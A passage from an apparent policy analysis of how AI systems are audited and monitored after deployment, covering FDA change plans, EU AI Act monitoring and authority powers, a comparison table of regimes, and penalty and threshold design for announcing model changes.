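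2. Clinicians label the new recordings without seeing the software's output, and the manufacturer keeps the test recordings separate from the training data.
3. The retrained version must raise fewer false alarms than the authorized one. It must also still detect most episodes of instability: the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate must be at least 88%.
4. If the new version passes both tests, the manufacturer records the results, updates the instructions and releases it. If it fails either, the old version stays in use.

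Suppose the retrained software raises fewer false alarms and detects 90% of episodes. If it is tested on 1,000 episodes, the lower end of the interval is 88.1% and the update passes, but with only 300 episodes the lower end is 86.6% and the update fails. The manufacturer therefore cannot make an update pass by testing it on too few patients. The manufacturer would need a new application to sell the new version for predicting instability before it begins.

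A plan like this settles in advance which changes are acceptable, much as Lu and colleagues proposed for the configurations of language models. However, the manufacturer runs the tests, so the FDA relies on it to follow the protocol and report the results honestly. The law allows the FDA to require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

The AI Act has a similar exemption for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes that the provider specified in its original documentation do not count as substantial modifications. The important difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas the provider of a credit scorer in the EU would both write and assess its own plan.

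### Monitoring for the whole life of a system

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies. The provider writes a monitoring plan, which becomes part of the technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the article sets no interval, sample size or error rate. A company that supplies a lender's model could therefore describe its monitoring as continuous if it checked the approval gap every week, even using a test with 8% power.

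This article requires providers to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but not routine changes. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A gap large enough to amount to unlawful discrimination could therefore qualify, but the provider would have to find it before reporting it.

If a provider builds a system, such as a hiring tool, on another company's commercial language model, it has to monitor the system, but the other company decides when the model changes. Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for such changes. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the system's provider needs. That agreement could include advance notice, but the public contracts Facchini examined do not guarantee it.

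The powers of national authorities matter more for outside monitoring than Article 72 does. Article 74 lets them obtain the provider's documentation and data, and in some cases the source code. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation also lets them inspect without warning and acquire products under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to use both powers remotely. An authority could therefore submit loan applications while posing as an ordinary customer, on dates the provider cannot predict. This would meet two of the conditions for catching a provider determined to pass. The Act gives private auditors and researchers no such powers, and it is not yet clear how often authorities will use theirs.

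The table compares the four older regimes on the points that matter most for monitoring.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act, high-risk systems | FDA change plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Auditor hired by the employer or vendor | Auditor hired by the platform, and the Commission | Usually the provider, with authorities able to investigate | Manufacturer, using tests the FDA approved |
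| What outsiders can see | Published summary | Published reports, and data for approved researchers | Mostly open to authorities only | Mostly open to the FDA only |
| Can the provider predict the checks? | Yes | Audits yes, inspections not necessarily | Its own yes, undercover tests no | Yes for its own tests |
| Must it report model changes? | No | No general duty | Only to a notified body, if it has one | Only if they fall outside the plan |
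| Main sanction | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Seizure, court orders or fines |

### Dates or changes?

Facchini proposes re-auditing a model after events that change it, instead of at fixed intervals. Providers would have to announce these events and name the model version in every response. Auditors would not need to audit a credit scorer's decisions three times in three years if it stayed the same, or wait a year to re-audit a model that changed a week after its last audit.

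The weakness of requiring providers to announce changes is that they must pay for an audit each time they do. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and a provider expects a penalty L if a hidden change is detected. By the rule from inspection games, announcing the change is cheaper than hiding it only if the chance of detection exceeds 50,000/(50,000 + L). If New York's daily fines applied to hidden changes and the provider expected to pay for 60 days, L would be about $90,000 and the chance of detection would have to exceed 36%. With a penalty of $15 million, 0.4% would be enough. A duty to announce changes therefore needs either large penalties or outside tests that are likely to find unannounced changes.

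The law would also have to say which changes count. Requiring a full audit for every change of server configuration would subject providers to constant audits for little benefit, but if only large changes counted, a provider could avoid an audit by making several small ones. For example, five updates that each widen the lender's gap by half a point would take it from 3 points to 5.5, past the limit of 5. None would require an audit under a rule that ignores changes of less than one point since the previous version. If the rule compared each update with the audited version, the second update would reach the one-point threshold.

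Facchini also suggests auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because the elite premium persisted from one model to the next. Such an audit could show which problems to expect in a new model, but that model would still need its own test, because the premium changed in size and form.

A sensible rule would therefore use both triggers. An announced change would lead to a prompt test of the affected property, and a poor result would lead to a full audit. Unannounced outside checks would give the provider a reason to report changes honestly. The audit should still expire after a fixed period, because the data can drift even when the provider has made no change to announce.
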